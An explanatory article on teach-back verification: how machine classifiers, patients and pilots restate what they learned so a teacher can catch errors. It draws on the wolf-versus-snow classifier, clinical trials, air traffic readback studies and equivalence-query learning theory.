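# Teach-back verification: a learner shows what it has learned so that a person can confirm or correct it

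## What teach-back is and how a machine can do it

Teach-back is a way to check what a learner has understood. The learner restates the lesson, and the teacher compares the restatement with what they meant to teach, then confirms or corrects it. Clinicians use teach-back with patients, and pilots do something similar when they read an instruction back to air traffic control. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built systems in which the learner is a machine and the teacher is a person. The machine may restate the lesson in a sentence, through a set of pictures or by performing an action. This check is useful because a machine can learn the wrong idea and still give right answers as long as both ideas lead to the same answers.

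Teach-back is a loop. The teacher explains something or gives examples, the learner restates what it has learned, and the teacher compares this with what was meant and corrects any errors. The learner then restates it again, because a correction can be misunderstood as easily as the first lesson. A protocol for dialysis patients, in *Influence of teach-back strategy on hemodialysis related knowledge level, self-efficacy and self-management*, sensibly requires educators to switch to another way of explaining a point if they have clarified it two or three times without success.

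Taneja, Sikka and Goel (2022), in *Human-AI Interaction Design in Machine Teaching*, describe a similar loop intended to make good use of the teacher's time. Machine teaching is the study of how people without machine learning expertise can train a model through interaction. They argue that a teacher works efficiently by correcting the learner's mistakes, and can see those mistakes only if the machine presents its own interpretation of the examples. Their interface for sorting texts picks an example that confuses the model, shows the model's current answer, and restates what the model has learned by highlighting in blue the words it treats as important. The teacher clicks the words that should matter, marks those that shouldn't, and approves substitutes for the important ones. The software then builds new training examples from these replies. User experiments were still in progress, so the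 paper gives no figure for how often teachers notice a wrong highlight.

Most of the machine learners relevant here are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. Fine-tuning is further, usually shorter, training that adapts an existing network to a particular task or manner. A reward function is a rule that scores what a system does, so that training can push the system towards higher scores. A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write sentences, including sentences about itself. Training produces a great many numbers, and nobody can simply read the learned rule off them, which is why people are interested in having the learner show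 what it has learned.

### A classifier that learned snow

The running example is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers built one to tell wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" when the picture had snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers had deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice.

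Wolf is the target concept, the category the teacher intends. Snow is the acquired concept, what the learner has actually picked up. Snow is a spurious signal because it appears with the right answer in the training photographs but is not part of what a wolf is. A husky standing in snow is a counterexample, a case where the two concepts give different answers. The 20 photographs contained no counterexample, so the labels fit both concepts equally well. Teach-back has to reveal the difference in some other way, and a machine has five main ways of doing so.

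A machine can teach back in words. A system with a language component might produce the sentence "a wolf is an animal on white ground", and any teacher would object at once. When a language model describes its own behaviour like this, the description is a self-report. Self-reports are easy to read but may not closely match what the system does. If one part of a system sorts the photographs and another writes the sentences, the writing part may well produce "long legs and a narrow muzzle", because that is how people describe wolves, even if the sorting part relies on the white ground.

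The learner can generate examples, such as new pictures of what it counts as a wolf. If it has learned to identify wolves by the snow around them, a picture of an empty snowfield would reveal the mistake. But a learner that has only seen wolves in snow is quite likely to generate a wolf in snow, and the teacher would approve the picture without noticing the mistake.

A counterfactual edit, a small change to an input that shows which feature alters the learner's output, avoids that problem. For example, the grass in a photograph of a husky can be whitened while the dog is left unchanged. If the learner's answer changes to "wolf", the edited picture is a counterexample that the teacher hardly needs to interpret. The method can only test the features the system chooses to edit, so a system that only recolours the fur won't reveal that the learner relies on snow.

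Visualizations mark the parts of an input that contributed most to an answer. *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced LIME, which makes them by varying a single input and fitting a simple model to the classifier's responses. A visualization over a photograph can clearly highlight the snow. It is less useful when it highlights the animal, because the same patch of neck could have mattered for its colour, texture or outline.

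The remaining form is demonstration, in which the learner acts while the teacher watches. The classifier might sort a new set of photographs, or a robot that has learned the same concept might look for a wolf and stop at the first snowdrift. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) recommends a human version called "show-me", in which a patient uses an inhaler in front of the clinician. A demonstration shows the learner's behaviour directly, but only in the situations it includes. If every wolf in the new photographs were in snow, the classifier's mistake would again go unnoticed.

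### Checks that resemble teach-back

The simplest alternative to teach-back is to ask "Do you understand?" AHRQ's *Tool*, the agency's guide to teach-back, gives two reasons why patients wrongly answer yes. Some only think they understand, and others are too embarrassed to admit confusion. Embarrassment has no obvious counterpart in a classifier, but overconfidence does. Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. One that has learned to detect snow instead of wolves could label a husky in a blizzard a wolf with a very high score, because the picture is full of snow.

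Verbatim repetition requires more of the learner but is still too weak a test. A person who repeats a sentence word for word has shown only that they heard it. Similarly, a classifier that returns the correct labels for its 20 training photographs hasn't shown which concept it learned, since either concept, or plain memorization, would produce those labels. Patients therefore have to use their own words, and a machine has to produce something the teacher did not supply.

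Engineers normally keep part of their data out of training and measure the learner's accuracy on this held-out portion. The score shows how often the learner is right on data from the same source, but a spurious signal usually runs through the whole source, so a learner that relies on it can still score well. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes a classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects, where guessing would have given 50%. The classifier had relied heavily on message headers and authors' names. A second version, trained after many of those features had been removed by hand, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Choosing by held-out score would therefore have meant choosing the worse classifier. Most of the study's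 participants, who were crowd workers with no background in machine learning, chose the better one when they saw the words each version relied on.

Research on explaining single decisions comes closest to machine teach-back and supplies much of its raw material. But a visualization of why a classifier labeled one photograph "wolf" covers only that photograph, while teach-back has to show the concept the classifier applies to every photograph. An explanation also doesn't complete teach-back until someone compares it with the target concept and acts on the result. The LIME paper addresses the first problem with a procedure that picks a small set of varied, representative cases to explain together. It addresses the second in a further experiment on the newsgroup classifier. Crowd workers struck out words they thought irrelevant, the researchers retrained the classifier without those words, and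 new workers inspected the result. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the classifiers did much better on the web pages, which none of the workers had seen.

### From conversation theory to expert systems

The word "teachback" comes from Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Pask developed conversation theory in the 1970s and set it out in *Conversation, Cognition and Learning* (1975). *Conversation Theory (Gordon Pask)*, a short summary for course designers, calls teachback the theory's "critical method of learning", in which one person teaches another what they have learned.

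Scott (2017), in *On Messages*, explains Pask's demanding standard: a learner understands a topic when they can teach it back both by a non-verbal demonstration and by an explanation of "how" and "why". "How" covers how to recognise an instance of the topic, build one or bring it about. "Why" covers how the topic relates to other topics. A chemistry student would have to carry out the reaction, describe the steps, and say why it takes place. The standard suits the wolf case because the snow classifier could pass on "how" with ordinary wildlife photographs, but asking for "why" might reveal that its category has no connection with muzzles, legs or dogs.

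Scott adds that everyday talk rarely meets this standard, since people do not regularly check their understanding by teachback. Mostly they do not need to, because they already share so much. But skipping the check occasionally leaves everyone wrongly thinking that everyone else knows what is going on, a point Scott takes from the cyberneticist Ranulph Glanville. Skipping it is riskier with a machine learner, because a person has much less reason to assume a shared background. Unlike a human pupil, a machine shown twenty pictures of wolves might learn to recognize the snow in them instead.

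Pask's own machines were the teachers, posing problems to a human learner and adapting to that learner's progress. Teach-back later spread well beyond these machines. *Training-of-trainers*, an account of a programme for improving medical laboratories, credits Pask with a technique the programme uses, in which future instructors teach the course back to one another while experienced trainers comment.

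Software engineers took up the idea in the 1980s to help them build expert systems. Heatherton and Vikan (1990), in *An Introduction to Expert Systems and Knowledge Acquisition Techniques*, describe an expert system as a program that imitates a human expert's problem-solving in a narrow field, usually using stored facts and if-then rules. They thought getting those rules from the expert was "perhaps the greatest hurdle" for the engineer. Experts leave out steps that have become automatic, and an engineer new to the field may fill the gaps with guesses.

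In *Information Technology and Communication*, Johnson explicitly connected this interviewing work with conversation theory, and in 1987 L. Johnson and N. E. Johnson published a full method of teachback interviewing. It began with a broad, shallow survey of the field. In the detailed interviews that followed, the expert explained a task to the engineer, who was the learner. The engineer taught it back, and the expert corrected the account until it was right, so the engineer's model of the expert's competence improved with each pass. Finally, the engineer checked the model's predictions with the people from the first survey and then with a separate group of experts. This last stage can catch errors that teach-back misses, because an expert can sincerely approve a description that does not match what experts do.

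It is hard to say how well the interviews worked. Heatherton and Vikan surveyed thirteen techniques for acquiring knowledge but did not list teachback separately, and they found little evidence about which technique suited which kind of knowledge. Some programs of the period already did part of the restating. TEIRESIAS, an assistant for building expert systems, showed an expert the program's knowledge and how the program had used it, and the expert then added to the rules or changed them. Theorists in the same decade described the exchange mathematically, with a learner proposing a rule and a teacher answering with a counterexample.

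### How many mistakes a check removes

Teach-back can fail because of the learner or the teacher. The learner's restatement may not match what the learner will actually do. How closely it matches is called its faithfulness. The teacher may also miss a mistake that the restatement shows plainly. The detection rate is the share of visible misunderstandings that the teacher notices. Either failure leads to a false acceptance, in which the teacher confirms a concept that the learner has learned incorrectly.

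A little arithmetic shows how the two combine. Let p be the share of learners with a wrong acquired concept, f the share of those whose restatement shows the mistake, and d the detection rate. Suppose that the teacher raises no false alarms and so accepts every learner who has understood. The teacher catches a fraction fd of the mistaken learners and accepts the rest, so the share still wrong among those accepted is

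p(1 − fd) / (1 − pfd).

Among 1,000 learners with p = 0.2, f = 0.8 and d = 0.6, 200 are mistaken. Of these, 160 produce a restatement that shows the mistake, and the teacher notices 96 of them. The other 104 pass, along with the 800 who were right. So 104 of the 904 accepted learners, about 11.5%, are still wrong, compared with 20% before the check. Together, the values of f and d result in more than half of the mistakes being missed, though neither value looks alarming by itself.

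The formula depends on f and d only through their product, so improving the weaker factor can lower the share more. A teacher who noticed every visible mistake would reduce it to 4.8%, while perfectly faithful restatements with the same inattentive teacher would reduce it only to 9.1%. If f is zero, a more careful teacher makes no difference. False alarms affect effort more than safety. A teacher who wrongly sent back 80 of the 800 sound learners would have 104 wrong among the 824 remaining, or 12.6%, and would do a lot of needless teaching.

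Failures in a second round of checking will seldom be independent of those in the first. If they were, a second round on the 904 accepted learners would cut the share from 11.5% to about 6.3%. But a teacher who overlooked the snow in one set of pictures will probably overlook it in the next, and a learner whose sentences do not match its sorting will keep producing such sentences. Changing the form of restatement between rounds, for example from words to counterfactual edits, gives the second check a better chance of catching what the first one missed.

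Increasing one of the two quantities can also reduce the other. A printout of every number in a neural network is faithful, but no teacher would detect anything in it. A one-line summary is easy to judge but may leave out the feature that matters.

*Why Should I Trust You?* roughly measures each. For faithfulness, the researchers used text classifiers simple enough that they knew which words, at most ten, determined each answer. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. For detection, they showed ten of the wolf classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two answers were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might use. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

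The conditions were favourable, with trained observers, a handful of pictures and a mistake that anyone can see once it is pointed out. Even so, three students still trusted the classifier and only two failed to mention snow, so at least one mentioned snow and trusted the classifier anyway. The students also saw the same pictures twice, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later husky and wolf experiment that controlled for the possibility that people try harder when they receive any explanation at all. Its control group saw a map unrelated to the classifier, and every genuine explanation method tested did better than that map.

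## Patients and pilots who repeat instructions back

Clinicians and air traffic controllers check that listeners have understood by having them repeat what they were told, and researchers have measured how well this works. In a clinic, the learner is a patient or a parent, and the lesson may be a diagnosis, a dose or a list of warning signs. In aviation, the learner is a pilot, and the lesson is usually a single instruction of a few words. The many clinical studies mostly measure what patients know or do afterwards, and rarely how often the clinician noticed a mistake, whereas aviation researchers have counted the mistakes directly from recordings.

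### How clinicians use teach-back

The clinician first explains one small part of the plan in plain language. AHRQ advises clinicians to "chunk and check", which means having the patient teach back each part before moving on to the next. A patient with new tablets might restate the dose before hearing about side effects. If the clinician waited until the end of the visit, the patient would have to restate the whole plan at once, and the clinician would have more to check.

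Before asking a patient to restate the instructions, the clinician makes a "framing statement", such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly" (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022, *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*). This puts the burden on the clinician, so a patient who gets something wrong has less reason to feel ashamed. It also makes the check work better, because a patient who thinks they are being tested may try to hide what they have not understood. AHRQ adds that teach-back is not a memory test. Patients may look at a handout while they answer, as long as they don't read it aloud.

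The clinician's request has to be open-ended, such as AHRQ's suggested question, "When you get home, what will you tell your partner about this visit?" For anything the patient must do with their hands, the clinician asks for a demonstration. AHRQ recommends this whenever a medicine is new or its dose has changed, because many patients who correctly say how much they will take, and when, still make mistakes when they show it. This mismatch between what patients say and what they do is a failure of faithfulness in a human learner, and a clinician who only listened would miss it.

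If the restatement is wrong, the clinician explains the point differently and asks again until the patient gets it right. AHRQ quotes a clinician at a paediatric practice who asked a mother what she was going to do when she got home. The mother could not repeat the instructions she had just heard, and the clinician wrote, "I had no idea she did not understand." After a second explanation, the mother could teach the instructions back.

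Without the question, that clinician would probably have asked whether everything was clear, and the mother would probably have said yes. Coleman (2026) argued in *Does that make sense?*, a talk to a bioethics conference, that relying on patients' own reports of their understanding undermines the quality and safety of care. Asking whether everything is clear can only identify patients who haven't understood if they answer differently from those who have. A kinder tone might persuade an embarrassed patient to admit confusion, but it won't help a patient who sincerely believes they have understood. Such patients are common. In a study of discharge instructions described by Seely and colleagues, most participants had an unsatisfactory grasp of at least one topic, and most of those participants did not know it.

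Seely and colleagues cite surgeons who argue that a signature on a consent form does not show that the patient understood it, and they propose teach-back as a way to check.

Clinicians cannot easily tell which patients have understood. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could state it correctly. Clinicians also overestimate how often they check. In a 2019 study described by Seely and colleagues, medical residents thought they used teach-back 60% of the time but used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time.

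In a study described by the American Academy of Family Physicians, 100 patients watched two videos, one of a physician using teach-back and one of a physician asking "Do you understand?" They strongly preferred the first. This suggests that patients don't find teach-back demeaning, a worry that leads some clinicians to avoid it.

### What the clinical studies found

Talevski and colleagues reviewed 20 studies published up to July 2019 and reported that teach-back was effective in 19 of them. Nine of the 20 were randomised trials. The reviewers rated four studies strong, nine moderate and seven weak.

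The 19 successes cover a very wide range of outcomes. In one, 25 women with breast cancer scored 62.9 on a happiness scale after a programme that included teach-back, against 29.8 for 25 women in a control group. The programme had eight to eleven sessions of up to two hours each, so the women could have become happier for many reasons besides restating what they had heard. In another, a study of 23 patients with heart failure, 30-day readmissions fell from 18% to 13%, a difference of about one patient.

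Other studies in the review measured understanding more directly. The largest one done in emergency departments randomised 408 patients with limited health literacy, and the teach-back group better understood their medicines, self-care and follow-up instructions. A weaker study compared patients before and after a department adopted teach-back. Patients recalled 70.0% of their discharge instructions before the change and 82.1% after it.

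A study of inhaler use shows why teach-back needs a second round. Of 42 patients with asthma or chronic lung disease, 86% used the inhaler correctly after one round, and all 42 did after a second. If the staff had stopped after one round, about six patients would have gone home with the wrong technique. The study had no control group, and success on the day doesn't show that patients would still use the inhaler correctly a month later.

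The main doubt about the clinical results is how long the benefit lasts. In a study of 171 people with type 2 diabetes, two groups received the same kind of education, and one of them also did teach-back. The teach-back group recalled more immediately after the session, but two weeks later the researchers found no difference in what the two groups had retained.

Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, studied the same decline in more detail at an emergency department in Delft, the Netherlands. They first studied 239 patients who had the usual discharge conversation, then trained the nurses and studied 244 patients who restated the information to a nurse after the doctor had left. Researchers asked both groups four questions about the diagnosis, the treatment, follow-up appointments and the symptoms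 that should bring the patient back, and repeated the questions by telephone two to four days later. The percentages are the shares of patients whose answers were incomplete or wrong.

| Topic | Usual discharge, same day | Teach-back, same day | Usual discharge, 2–4 days later | Teach-back, 2–4 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one topic | 49.0% | 11.9% | 53.1% | 34.1% |
| Diagnosis | 18.8% | 2.5% | 19.1% | 8.3% |
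| Treatment | 21.8% | 4.1% | 25.8% | 9.2% |
| Follow-up appointments | 13.4% | 3.8% | 12.1% | 6.1% |
| Symptoms that mean "come back" | 41.3% | 8.1% | 51.4% | 30.1% |

On the day of discharge, the share of patients with any gap in their knowledge was 37 percentage points lower in the teach-back group than in the usual-discharge group. By the telephone call, it was 19 points lower. The usual-discharge group changed little between the two tests, so those patients had probably never taken in most of what they didn't know on the telephone. The teach-back group forgot much more. Part of its lead on the day of discharge probably came from practice, because these patients had answered a nurse's questions on the same four topics just before the researcher tested them.

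The study was not randomised, and the two groups differed somewhat in education. Still, the difference that remained after several days is large for a conversation that added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a discharge of just over three minutes.

Even so, 29 of the 244 patients had a gap straight after the nurse finished checking. In some cases, the nurse may have heard a wrong restatement and accepted it, which is a false acceptance. In others, the patient may have forgotten the answer by the time the researcher asked. The scores cannot separate these explanations because patients were scored only after the nurse's check ended.

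Reviews published in 2026 reached more cautious conclusions than Talevski and colleagues did. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 studies, 13 of them on heart failure. Patients' knowledge and self-care improved fairly consistently, but readmissions did not consistently fall. In one study, patients retained more but returned to hospital within 30 days about as often as before. An earlier meta-analysis, which Seely and colleagues cite, estimated a 45% reduction in 30-day readmissions, based on a small number of trials with a high risk of selection bias.

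Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. They had moderate confidence that programmes including teach-back help parents measure children's medicines accurately, and low or very low confidence in every other benefit. They made 14 assessments of the risk of bias in the main results and rated none as low. The successful programmes also gave parents aids such as picture instructions or a standard syringe, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from teach-back.

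Two of the nine trials offered a more direct comparison. In one, 85 caregivers learned from visual aids how much fluoride toothpaste to put on a child's brush, and about half also did teach-back. The two groups came about equally close to the right amount. In the other, 60 children with diabetes and their mothers received teach-back, multimedia lessons or routine education. Teach-back raised self-care scores far above those of the routine group, but the multimedia lessons raised them almost as much. Şenol and colleagues doubted some of this trial's other results because long-term blood sugar fell implausibly far in both the teach-back and multimedia groups.

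Şenol and colleagues also summarise a 2026 meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues of randomised trials with adult patients and care partners. It found no consistent effect on knowledge. Patients' confidence in managing their health and their adherence to healthy behaviour improved, but the certainty of the evidence was low to very low.

This only partly conflicts with Talevski and colleagues' review. Their figure of 19 out of 20 is a count of favourable studies, including several without a randomised control group, and it gives a happiness score the same weight as a test of recall. The meta-analysis should count for more on whether patients know more, though its evidence is too uncertain to rule out a real benefit. Most likely, patients know more as they leave the clinic, and the advantage shrinks over the following days by an amount that varies between settings.

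### Remembering better and exposing mistakes

Teach-back can improve a patient's score in two ways. First, recalling something in one's own words makes it easier to recall later, which psychologists call the testing effect. This can happen even when nobody is listening. Second, the restatement can expose a mistake, but the clinician has to be listening to notice and correct it.

Suppose a doctor tells two patients to take a tablet twice a day. One restates this correctly, and saying it aloud helps the patient remember it at home. The other says "three times a day", and the doctor corrects the mistake. A week later both patients give the right answer. A trial that measures only their knowledge that week would show two equal successes for teach-back, even though the doctor detected a mistake in only one case.

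Both effects probably occurred in Delft. Mahajan and colleagues report that nurses often had to correct part of a restatement, such as the number of daily doses. The patients also rehearsed everything they had got right. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group of patients who restated the information into a recorder that nobody played back. Comparing this group with patients who only listened would measure the memory effect, and comparing it with ordinary teach-back would show how much the clinician's corrections added. None of the trials described here included such a group.

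Only the error-exposing effect carries over directly to machines. Producing a picture of a wolf does not change a trained classifier's parameters, so it will classify the next photograph as it would have before. A designer can use the teacher's corrections as new training data, but the teacher has to notice the mistakes first. The clinical trials are therefore weak evidence for machine teach-back, even where their results are good. The most relevant studies are those that record each mistaken restatement and what the teacher did next.

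### Readback and hearback

Air traffic controllers give pilots instructions all day, such as a clearance to land on a particular runway, and the pilots repeat the important parts back. This is called the readback. The controller listens to it and corrects any mistake, which is called the hearback. A correct readback usually needs no reply, so the pilot may not be able to tell whether the controller has checked it or has stopped paying attention.

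Pilots repeat instructions in nearly the same words the controller used. This would be a poor check in a clinic, but it suits aviation because pilots and controllers share a small standard vocabulary, and the usual danger is that the pilot mishears a number or a direction. Readback does not show what the pilot will do, since a pilot can repeat the right taxiway and still turn onto the wrong one.

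Researchers can use recordings to measure how often controllers catch pilots' wrong readbacks. The detection rate is the proportion of wrong readbacks that the controller corrects. It is approximate, since a controller may occasionally notice a harmless slip and leave it uncorrected. Reading back may also help pilots remember their instructions, but that does not affect the measurement.

In *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Cardosi (1994) measured how often pilots read messages back incorrectly and how often controllers caught the errors. A former controller and two pilots went through 48 hours of recordings from ten airport towers, half from periods of high workload and half from periods of moderate workload. The recordings contained 8,444 substantive messages, such as takeoff clearances or instructions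 to change radio frequency. Pilots read something back incorrectly 19 times, and controllers caught 12 of these errors (63%).

Nineteen errors are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 41% to 81%. But Morrow, Lee and Rodvold found something similar in a 1993 study, cited by Cardosi, of controllers who direct aircraft by radar near airports. Fewer than 1% of readbacks contained errors, and controllers corrected only half of them.

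These detection rates are poor for such favourable conditions. The controllers were professionals checking a restatement, usually one short sentence, of an instruction they had given a few seconds earlier. A person judging whether a set of pictures shows the right concept has a less exact standard to compare it with, and often much less practice.

The system still works well because pilots make so few mistakes. The seven missed errors amount to less than one in a thousand messages. Most of the safety here comes from learners being nearly always right, rather than from the check. If a machine learned the wrong concept a fifth of the time, a teacher with the same detection rate would miss many more errors.

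Readback can only expose a mistake in what the pilot reads back. The FAA report found that pilots gave a full readback to 28% of messages and a partial one to 37%. They answered another 27% with only an acknowledgement such as "roger" and 7% with just a microphone click, so about a third of the messages received no readback. If pilots misheard those as often as the ones they read back, the recordings would contain about ten further mistakes that controllers had no chance to notice, compared with the seven they could have heard and missed. This is a rough guess, since pilots may choose "roger" for the easiest messages. Cardosi accepts that short replies are often necessary on a crowded frequency.

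Pilots also made 78 requests for controllers to repeat all or part of a message. These requests are useful but come only from pilots who know they have missed something. Presumably, most of the 19 wrong readbacks came from pilots who thought they had heard correctly, just as a confident patient may sincerely answer yes when asked whether they understand.

### Longer messages

Cardosi measured a message's complexity by counting the pieces of information a pilot had to remember. "Cleared to land runway two niner" has two pieces, the clearance and the runway. Adding "left" makes three, because the pilot could now land on the parallel runway by mistake. The call sign, which the controller uses to address the aircraft, does not count.

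In the towers, fewer than 1% of messages led to a readback error or a request for a repeat at every length from one to five pieces of information. The rate was 1.4% for six pieces and 1.3% for seven. Length mattered much more in Cardosi's 1993 study of en route control, which handles aircraft cruising between airports. There the rate was 1–3% for clearances with one to four pieces and 8% for those with five or more. These longer clearances were only 4% of the messages but produced 26% of the readback errors, so a longer clearance was about eight times as likely as a shorter one to be read back wrongly.

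The studies do not establish why pilots coped better with long messages from towers. One plausible reason is that many tower messages follow a routine. A pilot waiting to take off expects to hear a runway, the wind and perhaps nearby traffic, in a familiar form. A long en route clearance may contain several changes the pilot could not have predicted. Pilots also had more practice with long messages from towers, where they were far more common and almost a third of all messages had five or more pieces.

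Morrow and colleagues found that partial readbacks were also more common after long messages, so a pilot is more likely to leave something out when there is more to get wrong. AHRQ's advice to "chunk and check" avoids both problems by keeping each restatement short. In aviation, however, every additional message takes up time on a frequency that other aircraft need.

### Hearing what one expects

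Controllers probably miss many readback errors because they hear what they expect to hear. A controller who has just said "two niner left" expects the same words back, and "two niner right" differs by only one word, spoken quickly over a radio. Confusing the left and right runways of the same number was the most common type of readback error on the tower recordings, accounting for four of the 19. The pilot may have made the original mistake for the same reason, since someone who normally lands on the right-hand runway expects to hear "right".

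A controller also has little reason to expect a mistake. The tower recordings had one wrong readback for every two and a half hours, among nearly 300 correct ones. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Anyone who checks a machine that is usually right has the same problem, because each correct restatement makes the next one seem less worth reading closely.

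The recordings do not prove that controllers missed wrong readbacks because they heard what they expected to hear. Cardosi points out that people have trouble catching errors while doing other tasks, and a busy controller could miss a wrong readback without mistaking it for the correct one. The only factor Cardosi could link to communication errors was similar call signs on the same frequency, but with so few errors, the study had little chance of identifying others.

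Controllers also seem to miss errors in whatever they are not listening for. Pilots replied 81 times with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and controllers corrected fewer than half of these replies. Some may have been slips by the right pilot, but a wrong call sign can also mean that the pilot of another aircraft has accepted the instruction. These discrepancies were four times as common as wrong readbacks, so rarity alone cannot explain why controllers left so many uncorrected. They may have been checking the runway or the heading and paying less attention to who was repeating it.

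Cardosi recommended that controllers listen for the call sign as well as the content, and warn pilots when similar call signs are in use. Pilots should ask when they are unsure instead of expecting the controller to catch a mistake. A pilot who reads back a guess and hears no correction may take the silence as confirmation, but controllers in the towers left more than a third of wrong readbacks uncorrected.

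## A learner that proposes a rule and a teacher who answers with a counterexample

A controller can check a readback in a second or two because the instruction fits in one sentence. A general rule is harder to check because it also covers cases that neither the learner nor the teacher has seen. Computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be learned from different kinds of information, has an exact version of teach-back for such rules. Researchers have calculated how many rounds a learner needs, and how that number grows when the teacher is unhelpful, inattentive or unsure.

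### Whole rules and single cases

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines this exchange as an equivalence query. The learner states a complete hypothesis about the target concept. If the hypothesis gives the right answer in every possible case, the teacher says yes and the lesson ends. Otherwise, the teacher says no and gives a counterexample, and the learner proposes a revised hypothesis. In a membership query, the learner picks a single case and asks whether it belongs to the target concept, and the teacher answers yes or no.

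Angluin illustrates membership and equivalence queries with poker. The target concept is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. In a membership query, the learner might ask about a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and the teacher would say no, because the twos lose. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher could show that this rule is too broad by returning the same twos and jacks, which fit the rule although the first hand loses. Or the teacher could show that it is too narrow by returning an example in which the first hand has no pair but wins because its queen beats the other hand's jack.

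A finite number of membership answers is generally too few to identify the whole target rule, according to *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026). The twenty labelled photographs of wolves and huskies amounted to twenty such answers, and the rule "snow" fitted all of them.

In an equivalence query, the learner states the exact rule it will use and the teacher never overlooks a mistake, so faithfulness and the detection rate are both perfect. The number of rounds still depends heavily on what else the teacher tells the learner when rejecting a rule.

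The two queries work well together. Suppose a mail program has to learn which messages to flag, and its owner wants it to flag messages that mention an invoice and urgent messages from the boss. The program first proposes to flag nothing, and the owner answers with a counterexample, an urgent message from the boss with an attachment. The program removes one feature at a time and asks whether the altered message should still be flagged. The owner says it should be flagged without the attachment, but not if it isn't urgent or isn't from the boss. The program therefore proposes to flag urgent messages from the boss, and the owner answers with a message that mentions an invoice and has an attachment. After two more questions, the program learns that only the invoice matters. It proposes to flag messages that mention an invoice as well as urgent messages from the boss, and the owner accepts this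 third proposal.

Angluin proved that this method needs at most m + 1 proposals and mn single-case questions for a rule with m alternatives and n features. A rule with 21 alternatives and 40 features would take at most 22 proposals and 840 questions. But if the teacher answers a wrong proposal with only "no", any learner would need more than a million questions for some rules of that size. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of a similar result for automata, simple machines that read a string and accept or reject it. If the target automaton accepts a single string, each "no" may rule out only one candidate. With counterexamples, the learner could propose an automaton that accepts nothing, and the teacher would have to reveal the accepted string because it is the only counterexample.

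### How much a counterexample helps

Even a truthful counterexample can be nearly useless. Suppose the correct rule picks out exactly one of n items, and each proposal must name one item. A wrong proposal disagrees with the correct rule on exactly two items, the one proposed and the correct one. An unhelpful teacher can always return the proposed item, which rules out only that item. The learner may then need n − 1 rounds, or 999 for a thousand items.

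Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* that if the teacher picks one of the two disagreements at random, the counterexample is the target itself with probability one half. The learner can then expect about two rejections before it knows the answer, however many items there are.

People can resemble the unhelpful teacher without meaning to. Someone who sees only the documents a search program selected can point out a wrong one, but not a right one that the program left out. Each correction then removes only one candidate. They could teach much faster by also checking some of the documents the program rejected.

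A learner could avoid the problem by proposing that no item is the target. Angluin (1990) explains in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that the only possible counterexample would then be the true item. This is one case of a general strategy in which the learner proposes a rule that classifies each item as most of the remaining candidate rules would. Every counterexample then eliminates at least half of the candidates, so N candidates take about log₂ N rounds.

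Braverman and colleagues nevertheless require each proposal to be one of the candidate rules, partly because a majority vote can produce something meaningless. Suppose the learner is trying to learn someone's ranking of three films, and the remaining candidates are ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority vote is circular. A person could not check that as a ranking and would rightly reject it.

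Their main result concerns teachers whose choice of counterexample is symmetric, meaning that if the learner's hypothesis and the target were swapped, the teacher would return the same counterexample, or choose among the possible ones with the same probabilities. A teacher who picks at random from the disagreements is symmetric, and so is one who reports the first disagreement in a fixed list of test cases. The teacher who always returned the learner's own item isn't, because after the swap that teacher would return the other item.

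With a symmetric teacher, the number of rounds depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class of candidate rules, a measure of how long a learner can remain uncertain. It is defined using a tree of cases in which each case has two possible answers, each answer leads to the next case, and every path fits at least one candidate rule. The dimension is the largest number of cases that every path in such a tree can have. For rules that pick out one target among n items, it is 1, because a "yes" settles every other case. For rules that accept every score above a cutoff, with eight possible cutoffs, it is 3, because each answer about a middle score can halve the possibilities.

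Braverman and colleagues proved that for any finite class of dimension L, a learner can finish in an expected number of rounds of order L, and that some symmetric teacher makes every learner take that many. The proof starts from a single counterexample, on which the learner's hypothesis and the target give different answers. One group of candidates agrees with the hypothesis on this case, and another agrees with the target. At most one of these groups can still have dimension L. If both did, placing the counterexample before their series of L cases would make a series of L + 1, which the definition of dimension L rules out.

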